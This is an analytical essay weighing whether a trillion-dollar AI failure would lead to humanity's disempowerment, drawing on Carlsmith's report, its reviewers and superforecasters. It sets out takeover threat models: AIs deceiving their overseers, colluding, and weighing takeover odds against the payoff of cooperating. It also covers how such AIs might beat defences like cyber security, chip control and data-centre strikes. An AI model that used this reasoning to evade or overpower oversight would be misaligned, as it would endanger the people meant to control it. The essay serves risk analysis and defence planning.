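- **Other advantages.** People can't build such systems, but they have enough else in their favour. They might use simpler AI tools, get useful work out of misaligned systems, secure their computers well, control access to computing power, or rely on the military strength they already have.

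Carlsmith thinks having aligned competitors would be great but might be too difficult. He calls other advantages mostly a temporary fix, if they work at all, because the most capable APS systems will keep improving. An advantage large enough to contain this year's systems may be too small for next year's. Maintaining it would take either a switch to aligned competitors or a degree of coordination that he doesn't find clearly plausible.

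Aschenbrenner also expects large numbers of narrow AIs to match a rogue APS system, but Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks it plausible, though not guaranteed, that APS systems would be systematically better at the tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, because they can make sophisticated plans and understand what is going on around them. He would be greatly comforted if they lacked this advantage. That would also weaken his second premise, because people would have less reason to build APS systems.

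A temporary fix could still help a lot if people used the time well. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligent "oracles", systems that only answer questions, could help people align APS systems. Carlsmith agrees that help from earlier, less frightening systems is one of the main ways things could go well. But he says oracles would help only if they answered with full truthfulness, didn't develop long-term goals of their own, and produced solutions that worked on APS systems or otherwise kept misaligned ones from causing trouble. The last condition gets harder to meet as more people become able to build APS systems.

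### The alignment tax and the balance of power

Carlsmith writes that the alignment tax holds back cautious developers and also puts people at a disadvantage if they want to use aligned systems to defend themselves against misaligned ones. Knowing how to align AI wouldn't be enough if the method worked only on weak systems, or if it required so much extra training and so many restrictions that the resulting systems couldn't compete.

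A tax that people pay once is much less dangerous than one that slows their progress every year. Imagine that aligned systems start with four times as much power as misaligned ones, and that the power of misaligned systems doubles every year. The table shows how many times as powerful aligned systems would be under three invented taxes:

| Alignment tax | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
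|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems lose 20% of their power once, then double every year | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Aligned systems grow by 80% a year | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Aligned systems grow by 50% a year | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

In the last row, aligned systems begin with a large majority of the power and lose it within five years. The one-off tax looks worse than the 80% growth rate at first, but it never threatens their lead. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large the tax is initially and how it changes as systems improve.

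Carlsmith summarises Levinstein's review as asking for more attention to this balance and to the advantages humans might have that don't come from intelligence. The request is useful because Carlsmith's premises can be true of very different worlds. In one, aligned systems run most of the economy and a few misaligned ones do a trillion dollars of damage. In another, nobody has managed to align any APS system. The chance of disempowerment should be much lower in the first world.

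The earlier premises make aligned competitors less likely. The third premise assumes that APS systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but are attractive to deploy. Anyone estimating the disempowerment step has to accept this, and so must give aligned competitors a lower chance than they would have at the start. Such competitors remain possible, because a few rich and careful developers might manage to build them, and a system that is hard to build may still perform well.

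Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise but said the vast majority of that probability was for subtly misaligned systems. This helps explain why he is so optimistic about rivalry: he imagines that most AI systems will have slightly wrong goals but people can still use them as guards and assistants. Carlsmith doesn't think subtle misalignment and elaborate twenty-year deceptions are the main possibilities. A system could have goals unrelated to human welfare and still do useful work as long as that served its goals.

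### Misalignment, deception and collaboration

Aschenbrenner thinks it implausible that many different AI systems would all fail in the same way. For humans to lose power, he argues, the systems would have to be misaligned in highly correlated ways and collaborate from the beginning to deceive people, even though any one of them could expose the others. He thinks it especially unlikely that rival countries would put the same or very similar systems in charge of their armed forces, so a takeover would still face a large opposing military.

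Carlsmith replied that Aschenbrenner was running together three things that could happen separately:

| | What happens | Carlsmith's case for disempowerment | Aschenbrenner's case for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated misalignment | Most of the best systems would seek power in unintended ways | Relies on this being widespread | Could survive it, if rivals still restrain one another |
| Correlated deception | Many systems hide their aims during the same period | Expects a lot of deception, but no joint plan | Fails if the deception lasts for years |
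| Active collaboration | Systems work together against humans | Allows for it, but doesn't need it | Needs it to be rare or to break down |

Carlsmith thinks an obvious possible cause of correlated misalignment is that nobody has worked out how to align APS systems. Even developers with little in common would then all build misaligned ones. The correlation could also be partial, if people could align weak systems but not strong ones.

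If ten developers each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned system, and their results are independent, the chance that all ten systems are misaligned is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same technique, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance is 50%. The expected number of misaligned systems is five in both cases, but people are almost certain to have at least one aligned system only in the first. Systems built with similar methods and data are more likely to all be misaligned than the same number of independent systems. The same is true when customers all run copies of one model.

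AI systems with different goals may each have an incentive to behave well while people are watching, so deception can be common without any coordination. Carlsmith thinks this incentive follows fairly directly from a system having long-term goals and a reason to seek power. He also doubts that disempowerment strictly requires much deception, as his example of the useful chimpanzees suggests.

Active collaboration is the most demanding of the three. Carlsmith says he isn't assuming it, but he thinks it's possible. He suggests that copies of the same system might share information and coordinate much better than human groups, and that even systems with fairly different goals might work together against humans.

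Rivalry could give AIs a reason to treat humans well. If two AI blocs each held 45% of the world's power and humans held 10%, humans could decide which bloc won, so both would have reason to seek their support. But the blocs could also agree to split the human share and avoid a costly fight. That would depend on each trusting the other to keep the agreement, and people could try to undermine that trust. If one bloc grew to 60%, human support would no longer decide the outcome, so humans would lose this leverage even if the blocs never collaborated.

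Carlsmith expects humans and weaker misaligned systems to bargain, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's picture than a single AI bloc would be. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagree about how long humans would have something to bargain with.

### Setting one AI against another

Aschenbrenner argues that even if alignment is hard, telling one system to "fight" another won't be very hard. People could order a system to counter a rival's disinformation, block its hacking or defend against its robot army. He thinks the United States would have a very strong incentive to make sure its military AI resisted China's, and that only an extreme failure would lead the two to ignore their basic programming and cooperate.

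On Open Philanthropy's form, Carlsmith replied that getting a misaligned system to fight in a way people are happy with is much the same problem as aligning it. The system will, by assumption, try to gain power in some circumstances, so people have to control its incentives and opportunities closely. A war makes this harder, because people who want their system to win will be tempted to give it more resources, more freedom to act and greater capabilities. Their system could then become a greater danger than the enemy AI it defeated.

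The problem is less serious for tasks that people can check. A system that looks for security flaws in another system's code doesn't need weapons or much freedom. It can report a flaw, and engineers can confirm it before they act. People can't do this kind of checking when they order a system to defeat an army as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore more convincing for inspection than for war, though the reports would be harder to check if the inspecting systems were much more capable than the people checking them.

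AIs could also help protect humans by informing on each other. Carlsmith agrees that it would be useful if one AI truthfully exposed another's deception, and thinks people should try to create incentives for this. A plot quickly becomes harder to keep secret as more independent systems learn of it. If twenty systems know and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that they all stay silent is about 12%. If the twenty are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 90%. People would also need a way to verify the reports, or a misaligned system could get rid of honest rivals by falsely accusing them.

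The incentive to report a takeover plot may disappear once the plot has a real chance of success, which is when people most need informers. Suppose a system values the reward for reporting at 10 and its share of a successful takeover at 1,000, and gets nothing if the plot fails. If it thinks the plot has a 0.5% chance of success, staying silent has an expected value of 5, so it would do better to report. At 5%, the expected value of silence is 50, so it would do better to stay silent. This fits Carlsmith's view that most ways of restraining misaligned systems, informers included, are temporary unless people also solve the alignment problem.

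### When competition itself pushes humans out

Competition could also make humans weaker. Carlsmith's report uses the example of the clever chimpanzees to show how this might start. Scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and give them food and entertainment in return for designing vaccines and devising winning political and military strategies. Soon anyone who refuses to use the chimpanzees loses elections, falls behind in business or risks defeat by a rival army. Because people are competing with one another, they give the chimpanzees more and more influence, and some of the chimpanzees eventually find opportunities to take power for themselves.

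In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control in this way without any sudden takeover or coordinated power-seeking. They start by noting that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to serve human interests, even when voters and consumers don't force them to.

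As AI replaces human labour and judgement, that reason becomes weaker. In the economy, people lose their wages and then their role in making decisions. In culture, AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and so influence what people want. A government that relies on AI for revenue, administration and security can work efficiently with little participation from its citizens. These changes can reinforce one another. A population with less economic power has less political influence, and a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to protect their incomes.

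Rivalry pushes companies and countries to hand more control to AIs. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a cautious country may worry about its neighbours. Each can have good reasons for handing over more control, even if none of them wants the overall result. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, adds that voluntarily giving AIs power can make a later rebellion easier, since an AI can more easily sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity if it already does most of the security work.

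Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit Carlsmith's premises well. It could happen without a trillion-dollar failure, and some versions involve no power-seeking by AI. But the same pressures would persist after such a failure, making it harder for people to take back control when their rivals had given it up too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the most convincing versions of the theory either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans in power. Humans own the capital now, and if AI systems earn no wages, those owners receive all the income. If the systems do earn wages, competition among them may drive those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. A business owner can also let an AI make every decision and still own the business, so competition doesn't obviously push people to hand over ownership.

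This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose their wealth simply because they lost their jobs, but a weaker one to the idea that they would lose control. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. Humans might likewise remain the legal owners of an economy whose decisions they couldn't understand or reverse. But Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, so the example also suggests that people at the top notice when they are losing power and resist.

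*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about the present. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were aligned and truthful, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and it shouldn't be too hard for such a small group to agree on a response. The notes put scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this figure is a guess. Concentration of power would still be bad for everyone else, but it wouldn't satisfy Carlsmith's premise if the AI systems were doing what their owners intended.

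The notes also discuss whether AI systems could stay somewhat misaligned without plotting against anyone, the condition in which gradual disempowerment is most distinctive. People would presumably ask millions of very fast systems to work on alignment while the process was under way. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, later ones would be better aligned and the danger would shrink. If they sabotaged the work, the problem would be power-seeking AI again. The notes allow for a middle course in which competition gives people a reason to keep using flawed systems. In one example, about twenty leading companies sell AIs that flatter their users, who come to prefer systems that play down the long-term danger.

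Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He thinks the process could branch, stop or reverse because people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and start conflicts over it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

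Jedlička is right that a forecast without strikes, elections or revolts leaves out a lot of history. His objection is strongest while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers. A general strike can bring down a government that depends on the strikers, but it would do little to one that had automated their jobs. Opposition could therefore save people if it came soon enough. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause severe social disruption before the technology itself does.

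### What a small lead would mean

If the best AI systems are about equally capable, it is harder for any one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith thinks a realistic lead might still be enough, but he accepts that anyone who believes this has to explain why no country or company has already taken over the world.

He suggests three possible answers. Advanced AI could provide far more technological power in absolute terms than earlier leaders had. Technology and the economy might also change much faster and less evenly, so that a lead grows before rivals can catch up. And power may have tended to become more centralised over history, in which case the absence of a world government so far is weaker evidence about the future.

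The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows why a lead may not be enough to dominate rivals. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but it did not use its monopoly to subdue them all. It had few bombs at first, and using them to conquer the Soviet Union would have meant enormous losses. Its leaders may also not have wanted to rule the world. That last explanation might not apply to an AI. Levinstein says humans aren't especially power-seeking, and he asked Carlsmith to pay more attention to this. If he is right, human restraint is a poor guide to how power-seeking AIs would behave.

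Progress would have to be very fast for a lead of a few months to become overwhelming. For a developer three months ahead to have systems ten times as capable as its nearest rival's, capability would have to double about every 27 days, or about every 55 days with a six-month lead. A lead of months is therefore reassuring if progress stays well below these speeds, but much less so if AI research suddenly accelerates. Comparing public models can also understate a company's lead, because it may be running a much stronger model internally.

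A small lead also has a drawback, because when many developers are close to the frontier, more of them can make a disastrous mistake. If each developer has a 2% chance a year of releasing a dangerous system, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with five developers and 33% with twenty. Models that anyone can download spread capability further. They give defenders more tools, but nobody can recall every copy if a model turns out to be dangerous.

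Most importantly, AI systems could be almost equal in power to each other and still be far more powerful than humans. In the click-maximiser example, people lose even though the AIs are almost perfectly matched.

An invented example shows how much this matters for the disempowerment step. Two forecasters agree that, after a trillion-dollar failure, there is a 10% chance of a unipolar world, and a 90% chance that humanity would lose power in one. One thinks rivalry would protect humans well in a multipolar world and puts the chance of disempowerment there at 12%, while the other puts it at 34%. Their overall estimates are 20% and 40%, the same as Aschenbrenner's and Carlsmith's. If both became certain that no system would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, their estimates would fall only to 12% and 34%.

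## Whether human defences could hold

An AI more capable than people would still have to take control of computers, factories, money and weapons that belong to somebody else. Human security measures might stop it even if rival AIs didn't. Carlsmith thinks very capable systems could face important limits, and he calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. He distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable". An AI could outperform every living scientist and still be unable to do everything that physics allows.

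### What a power-seeking system would need

Carlsmith lists things that would help such a system, and people already guard or compete for most of them. The table gives the main ones. Most of the constraints come from his report, and the defences are natural responses to them.

| What the system needs | What stands in its way | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Governments, banks and laboratories monitor activity, and large projects need visible buildings and equipment | Audits, identity checks on customers, inspections |
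| Hacking | Success depends on the defences of the time | Automated searches for security flaws, quick repairs |
| Computing power | Other users want the same chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars | Records of who holds chips, and the ability to cut off their power |
| Money | The system starts with little and faces competition | Checks on payments, freezing of accounts |
| Automated infrastructure | Many machines still need human workers | Manual controls, people at critical points |
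| Human labour | The system has to pay, persuade or threaten people, who may report it | Protection for informers, policing |
| New technology | Research can need laboratories, materials and slow experiments | Control of laboratories and dangerous materials |
| Destructive capacity | Armed forces guard existing weapons | Separate chains of command, physical security |

The list also includes broader social influence, such as manipulating political debate, lobbying against monitoring, or supporting particular candidates and dictators. This is harder to defend against because much of it is legal when people do it.

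How well these defences protect people depends on whether an AI system needs everything on the list or only one thing. If people block each of four routes 90% of the time, independently, a system that needs all four succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while a system that needs only one succeeds 34% of the time.

The truth is somewhere in between, because some items can replace others, but not all of them can be replaced. A system that can't hack into a data centre might rent space in one with money it earned honestly. But neither money nor hacking will keep a power station running if there are no robots to maintain it and no people willing to, so people get the most protection from guarding the things that have no substitute.

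### Cyber defence

Aschenbrenner thinks hacking is central to the danger because software could use it to take control of infrastructure and armed forces. On Open Philanthropy's form, he predicts that many narrow, very advanced AIs will be defending computers by the time APS systems arrive. Carlsmith replied that these AIs would help a great deal if they worked, but he found it plausible that APS systems, or attackers in general, would have the advantage. He also had a low opinion of the state of cybersecurity in 2021.

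He referred Aschenbrenner to work by Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. In their 2019 paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, they argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple model shows how this could happen with security flaws. In the model, a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers get in only if they find at least one that defenders missed.

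| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. Aschenbrenner's defensive AIs could therefore make important software very secure after a dangerous period.

But the model assumes that defenders repair everything they find, and real organisations often don't. Hospitals and factories run old equipment they can't easily update. If defenders found 99% of the flaws but repaired only half of those, attackers who also found 99% would get in almost every time.

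AI systems can already carry out long cyberattacks without human help, at least in simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

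The simulation left out active defenders and much of the security software that companies use, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It therefore showed that an AI could capture a weakly defended network, whereas Aschenbrenner is relying on strong defences. The institute had also told the model to attack, so the result is evidence of ability but little evidence of what a system would choose to do.

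Weakly defended networks still matter, because an AI that only needs somewhere to run can attack whichever ones are easiest to break into. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of success, attacks on five such networks would have an 83% chance of capturing at least one. An AI trying to seize a particular weapons system has to beat that system's defences. Cyber defence is therefore more promising for protecting a few critical targets than for keeping a rogue AI off every computer.

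Carlsmith also pointed out that an AI could gain power without hacking, by trading with people or by deceiving, persuading or threatening them. Perfectly secure software wouldn't prevent any of that.

### Chips and data centres

Aschenbrenner thinks AI's dependence on computing power gives people an especially good way to control it, because chips are physical objects. If a misaligned system started wreaking havoc, he would have the US Navy stop shipments of chips and use Tomahawk missiles to destroy the system's data centres. He thinks a takeover would require most, or at least a large fraction, of the world's computing power, and he asks on Open Philanthropy's form why we would let that happen.

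Carlsmith agreed that tracking computing power would help people notice and respond to dangerous AI. His main objection was that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a misaligned system, once trained, could pose a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips.

Rough arithmetic supports him. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as running it. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over three months. In the next three months, the same chips could produce 45 trillion tokens, enough for about 570,000 copies running continuously at ten tokens a second. If missiles destroyed 99% of the chips, the rest could still run 5,700 copies, or 570 if running the model used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training did.

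Physical control of chips seems better at stopping a rogue AI from growing than at getting rid of it. By the same arithmetic, an AI with 1% of the chips would need 25 years to repeat its original training run, and training a more capable successor could take longer. Carlsmith notes that rogue systems could improve their software to need less computing power. A tenfold improvement would cut the 25 years to two and a half, which still gives people time to act. A rogue system also could not easily build its own chip factory in secret.

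People would also have to use this control. Carlsmith gives several reasons why they might not:

- The system could buy computing power, or trick or threaten somebody into providing it.
- It could anticipate an attack and hide or defend its most important facilities.
- Dangerous work might be going on inside a government or a respectable company.
- Officials might not be sure enough of the danger to act, or might find the political or military cost too high.
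- There might be too many dangerous projects to stop them all.

Missiles are useful only against an AI that stays in a few known buildings. If copies had spread to ordinary computers around the world, people would have to consider much more destructive measures. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI programs to hunt down the rogue one or crowd it out. None offered a reliable solution, and the first two would themselves do enormous harm.

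### Armies, electricity and physical work

Aschenbrenner also relies on rival armed forces staying under separate command, which makes it harder for an AI to capture all the world's weapons at once. But the forces still under human control would need a target. Carlsmith notes that an AI might lack the "return address" that makes threats of retaliation work between countries. It could also make backups of itself, and biological weapons wouldn't harm it.

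Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the advantages people have besides weapons. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing 2023) points out that an AI might begin with no physical presence or money. It would also depend on electricity and the internet, which could make a takeover much harder. It might want people around to trade with, since they could do physical work for it. Even if it could take over, it might have simpler ways to get what it wants.

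These advantages would be large in a world like today's, but Carlsmith notes that people may have automated much more of the world's infrastructure by the time they build APS systems. He thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories would be especially useful to a misaligned system. Cutting off an AI's electricity would also harm people if hospitals and water supplies used the same grid.

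Garfinkel notes on Open Philanthropy's form that thousands of people with different skills worked on the International Space Station, using many separate pieces of software. If AI systems take over this kind of work, they may also do it as a network of separate parts. Dangerous behaviour might then arise from how the parts interact, even if no single part seeks power. Garfinkel thinks keeping people in the loop would then be much more promising, and Carlsmith agreed that such a network would make him more optimistic. People could check what passes from one part to the next, provided competition hadn't already pushed them out of those jobs.

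Killing everyone would be even harder than taking control. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon studied whether AI could do it through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule out extinction, but concluded that it would be immensely difficult to cause because people are numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable. An AI would need to intend extinction, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to survive without human maintenance.

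The study analyses scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It is more reassuring about extinction than about disempowerment. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, but they might have no power over what happened next. An AI that wanted control could also keep people alive to maintain its machines, so it wouldn't need to operate without human maintainers, one of the hardest requirements on RAND's list.

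### How much power an AI would want

A defence that would fail against an AI trying to rule the world might be enough against one that only seeks a bigger budget. Thorstad's 2026 paper is therefore relevant to whether human defences could hold, although his main question is whether AI systems would seek dangerous amounts of power at all.

He separates three claims that people often run together:

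- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's case needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice the rest for one. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one must show both that power would be useful to them and that they would find humanity's loss of power acceptable.

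One common argument for this claim starts from misalignment, which can be harmless. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Thorstad says the argument requires far more extreme misalignment, such as an AI that minds some kinds of human disempowerment much less than it should, or one that values another goal enough to outweigh the harm.

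He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests in places with many keys. But he thinks such examples depend on very simple systems, and that modern language models understand much better what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. Its answer was no, for moral reasons.

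This answer is weak evidence about a system with real opportunities to seize power, because a misaligned system that wanted people to deploy it would have a reason to give the same answer. Still, Thorstad's example counts against the older worry that an AI would cause a disaster by taking a badly worded instruction literally.

Thorstad also examines the power-seeking theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Entering a room leaves it free to move between several states, while shutting down keeps it in one state forever. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, entering a room is best at least as often as shutting down. More generally, under most reward functions the agent does best by keeping its options open.

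The first of Thorstad's three objections is that resisting shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that an AI would take everyone's resources, but their theorems don't show this.

In his next objection, the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and therefore that people could make AI safe just by offering it this choice. A sensible agent would presumably realise that the states in Dreamland were much alike and not care how many there were. But then the number of states wasn't a good guide to its behaviour in the original example either.

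Finally, Thorstad objects that an AI acts on the values it has, and we may learn little about it by shuffling those values. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling the values he places on helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a criminal. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random.

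These are good objections to using the theorems as a forecast. But they only remove an argument for expecting catastrophe, and don't show that AI systems will have modest aims. Carlsmith has conceded that instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report, but he thinks it is compatible with human behaviour. People do seek power when it is easy to get, and he considers this dangerous enough even when ethics and laws restrain them.

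Levinstein and Rushing are also unsure how much power an AI would seek. They expect an AI with goals to put itself in a strong position to achieve them, as a chess player controls the centre of the board before knowing how the game will end. But a strong position needn't involve controlling the resources humanity depends on. They say most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States. This fits Levinstein's comment to Carlsmith that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

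They think takeover could still be attractive if, for example, an AI saw people as a threat to its survival or needed huge quantities of a material that people also need. They see a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. This estimate isn't directly comparable to Levinstein's 50% for the disempowerment step, which is conditional on a trillion-dollar failure having already happened.

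The same assumption weakens Thorstad's argument at this step, because after such a failure people would know that some systems had pursued their own aims even though this did great harm to humans. Those systems might still be seeking much less than control of the world. Carlsmith allows that people might remove a system's willingness to harm humans directly while leaving it misaligned in other ways.

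Modest aims also make defences more effective. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a later essay by Carlsmith, drops the assumption that an AI could take over easily by many different paths, so the AI has to weigh more complicated trade-offs before trying. Suppose a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If cooperating with people gives an AI 90% of what a successful takeover would, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI that gets only 1% from cooperating should try at any chance above 1%. Defences that reduced the chance of success from 95% to 50% would deter the first AI but not the second.

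### One rogue system or many

Aschenbrenner's defences work best when people can tell which system is hostile and can manage without it. Both conditions are much easier to meet when there is a single rogue AI than when misaligned systems are in use throughout the economy.

| Defence | Against one rogue system | Against widespread misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Can protect critical targets, but not every weak network | Many of the systems already have legitimate access, and some may be running the defences |
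| Control of chips | Good at stopping growth, less good at finding hidden copies | Cuts off services that people depend on |
| Separate militaries | Hard for one system to capture them all | Much weaker if each military relies on misaligned AI |
| Human physical work | Strong while robots are scarce | Weak once machines do most essential work |

Turning off dangerous AI systems would cost more if the economy depended on them heavily. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year. If the dangerous systems accounted for 1% of that, switching them off for a year would cost about $1 trillion, roughly the same as the failure that prompted it. If they accounted for half, it would cost more than $50 trillion, and people might die because food and medicine didn't reach them. A government facing those losses might well leave the systems running a little longer despite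 the danger.

"Why would we let it?" is a good question about one AI trying to seize the world's chips, but if misalignment were widespread, people would already have let AI systems use most of those chips because they were useful. Carlsmith says on Open Philanthropy's form that he isn't assuming the dangerous systems would be confined to a few identifiable data centres.

The defences most likely to survive in such a world are those people can operate without AI. People could keep manual controls for power grids, put human officers in charge of weapons, and train enough workers to maintain food and water supplies during a shutdown. They could then replace dangerous systems a few at a time instead of turning everything off at once. But these precautions cost money every year, so companies and countries under competitive pressure have a reason to drop them before anything goes wrong.

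## Why superforecasters put the step at about 5%

In 2022 and 2023, a group of superforecasters answered the same questions as Carlsmith's reviewers. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology, and thought people would probably build APS systems and find them hard to align. But they gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would end in humanity's disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

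### How Good Judgment collected the forecasts

The company Good Judgment grew out of a research project led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, first proposed the work on Carlsmith's report. After the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract.

The project started with 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts. They answered the survey separately in September 2022, and 17 agreed to publish their reviews. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters added their own. The 5% is the median of this larger group's latest forecasts after a final round of updates in May 2023. The original 21 had a median of 13.5% when they answered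 separately.

| Premise | Carlsmith | 21 superforecasters alone, 2022 | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment step | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
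| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, which may be why the median for the first premise rose. The median for disempowerment fell over the same months. That may be because the discussion changed people's minds or because the newcomers were more optimistic than the original 21, but the medians alone don't show which.

Good Judgment would probably prefer the later figure of 5% to the earlier 13.5%. *Not So Fast*, its reply to claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters, objects to using forecasts that people made largely alone, because the company considers discussion and updating essential to its method. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also makes forecasts less independent, so I wouldn't treat the whole drop as a gain in accuracy.

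### Where the gap with Carlsmith opens

The superforecasters' first three probabilities multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. After the fourth premise, the two products are fairly close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. The disempowerment step then lowers theirs to 0.5% and his to 5.4%. If they had used his 40% for this step and kept their other answers, their product for all six premises would have been 1.7% instead of 0.2%.

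Their answer to the sixth premise widens the gap. Multiplying their last two answers gives a 2% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to a catastrophic loss of human power, compared with Carlsmith's 38%. So a broad definition of disempowerment can't explain the difference. If the superforecasters were counting mild losses of power, their 5% would be even more optimistic than it looks.

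### The range of individual answers

The first-round answers for disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%. Nine of the 21 forecasters gave 5% or less, and only two gave more than Carlsmith's 40%. One wrote "Less than .5%", which the published median excludes. Including it would lower the median from 13.5% to 12%.

The AI experts and the other forecasters gave similar answers for disempowerment but very different ones for the premises on either side of it:

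| | AI experts (10) | Other superforecasters (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-dollar failure, median | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment step, median | 13.5% | 10% |
| Disempowerment step, range | 0% to 70% | Below 0.5% to 40% |
| Existential catastrophe, median | 20% | 95% |

The experts were much less likely to expect a trillion-dollar failure. One gave it a 2% chance but put the chance of disempowerment at 50% if it happened, much like Anonymous 1 among the written reviewers. Another gave the failure a 0.001% chance and put the chance of disempowerment at only 1% if it happened. That 1% is hard to interpret because it applies to a world this forecaster considered almost impossible.

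Multiplying each superforecaster's answers to the fourth and fifth premises allows for different views about when correction would work. The median product among the 21 is 1.6%, and the highest is 21%, below Carlsmith's 26%. Their optimism therefore doesn't depend on which of the two premises they applied it to, or on a few extreme answers.

### Did multiplying make the estimates too low?

Comparing the superforecasters' overall estimates with the products of their six answers gives a rough check for the multiple-stage fallacy, which Good Judgment's survey had also asked them about:

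- Fourteen overall estimates are consistent with the product of that person's six answers.
- Two AI experts gave overall estimates far above their products: 5% against 0.007%, and 15% against 0.4%.
- One of the other forecasters gave 5% against a product of 2.8%, while another gave 12% against 16%.
- One answered "20% or around 0%", with a product of about 0.0002%.
- The last two don't allow a fair comparison. One skipped a premise, and the other gave two sets of answers, which Carlsmith averaged.

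Some of the fourteen may have entered the product as their overall estimate, so the agreement between the two isn't strong evidence that they had checked for bias. Where the two differed most, the overall estimate was higher than the product, as Soares would expect.

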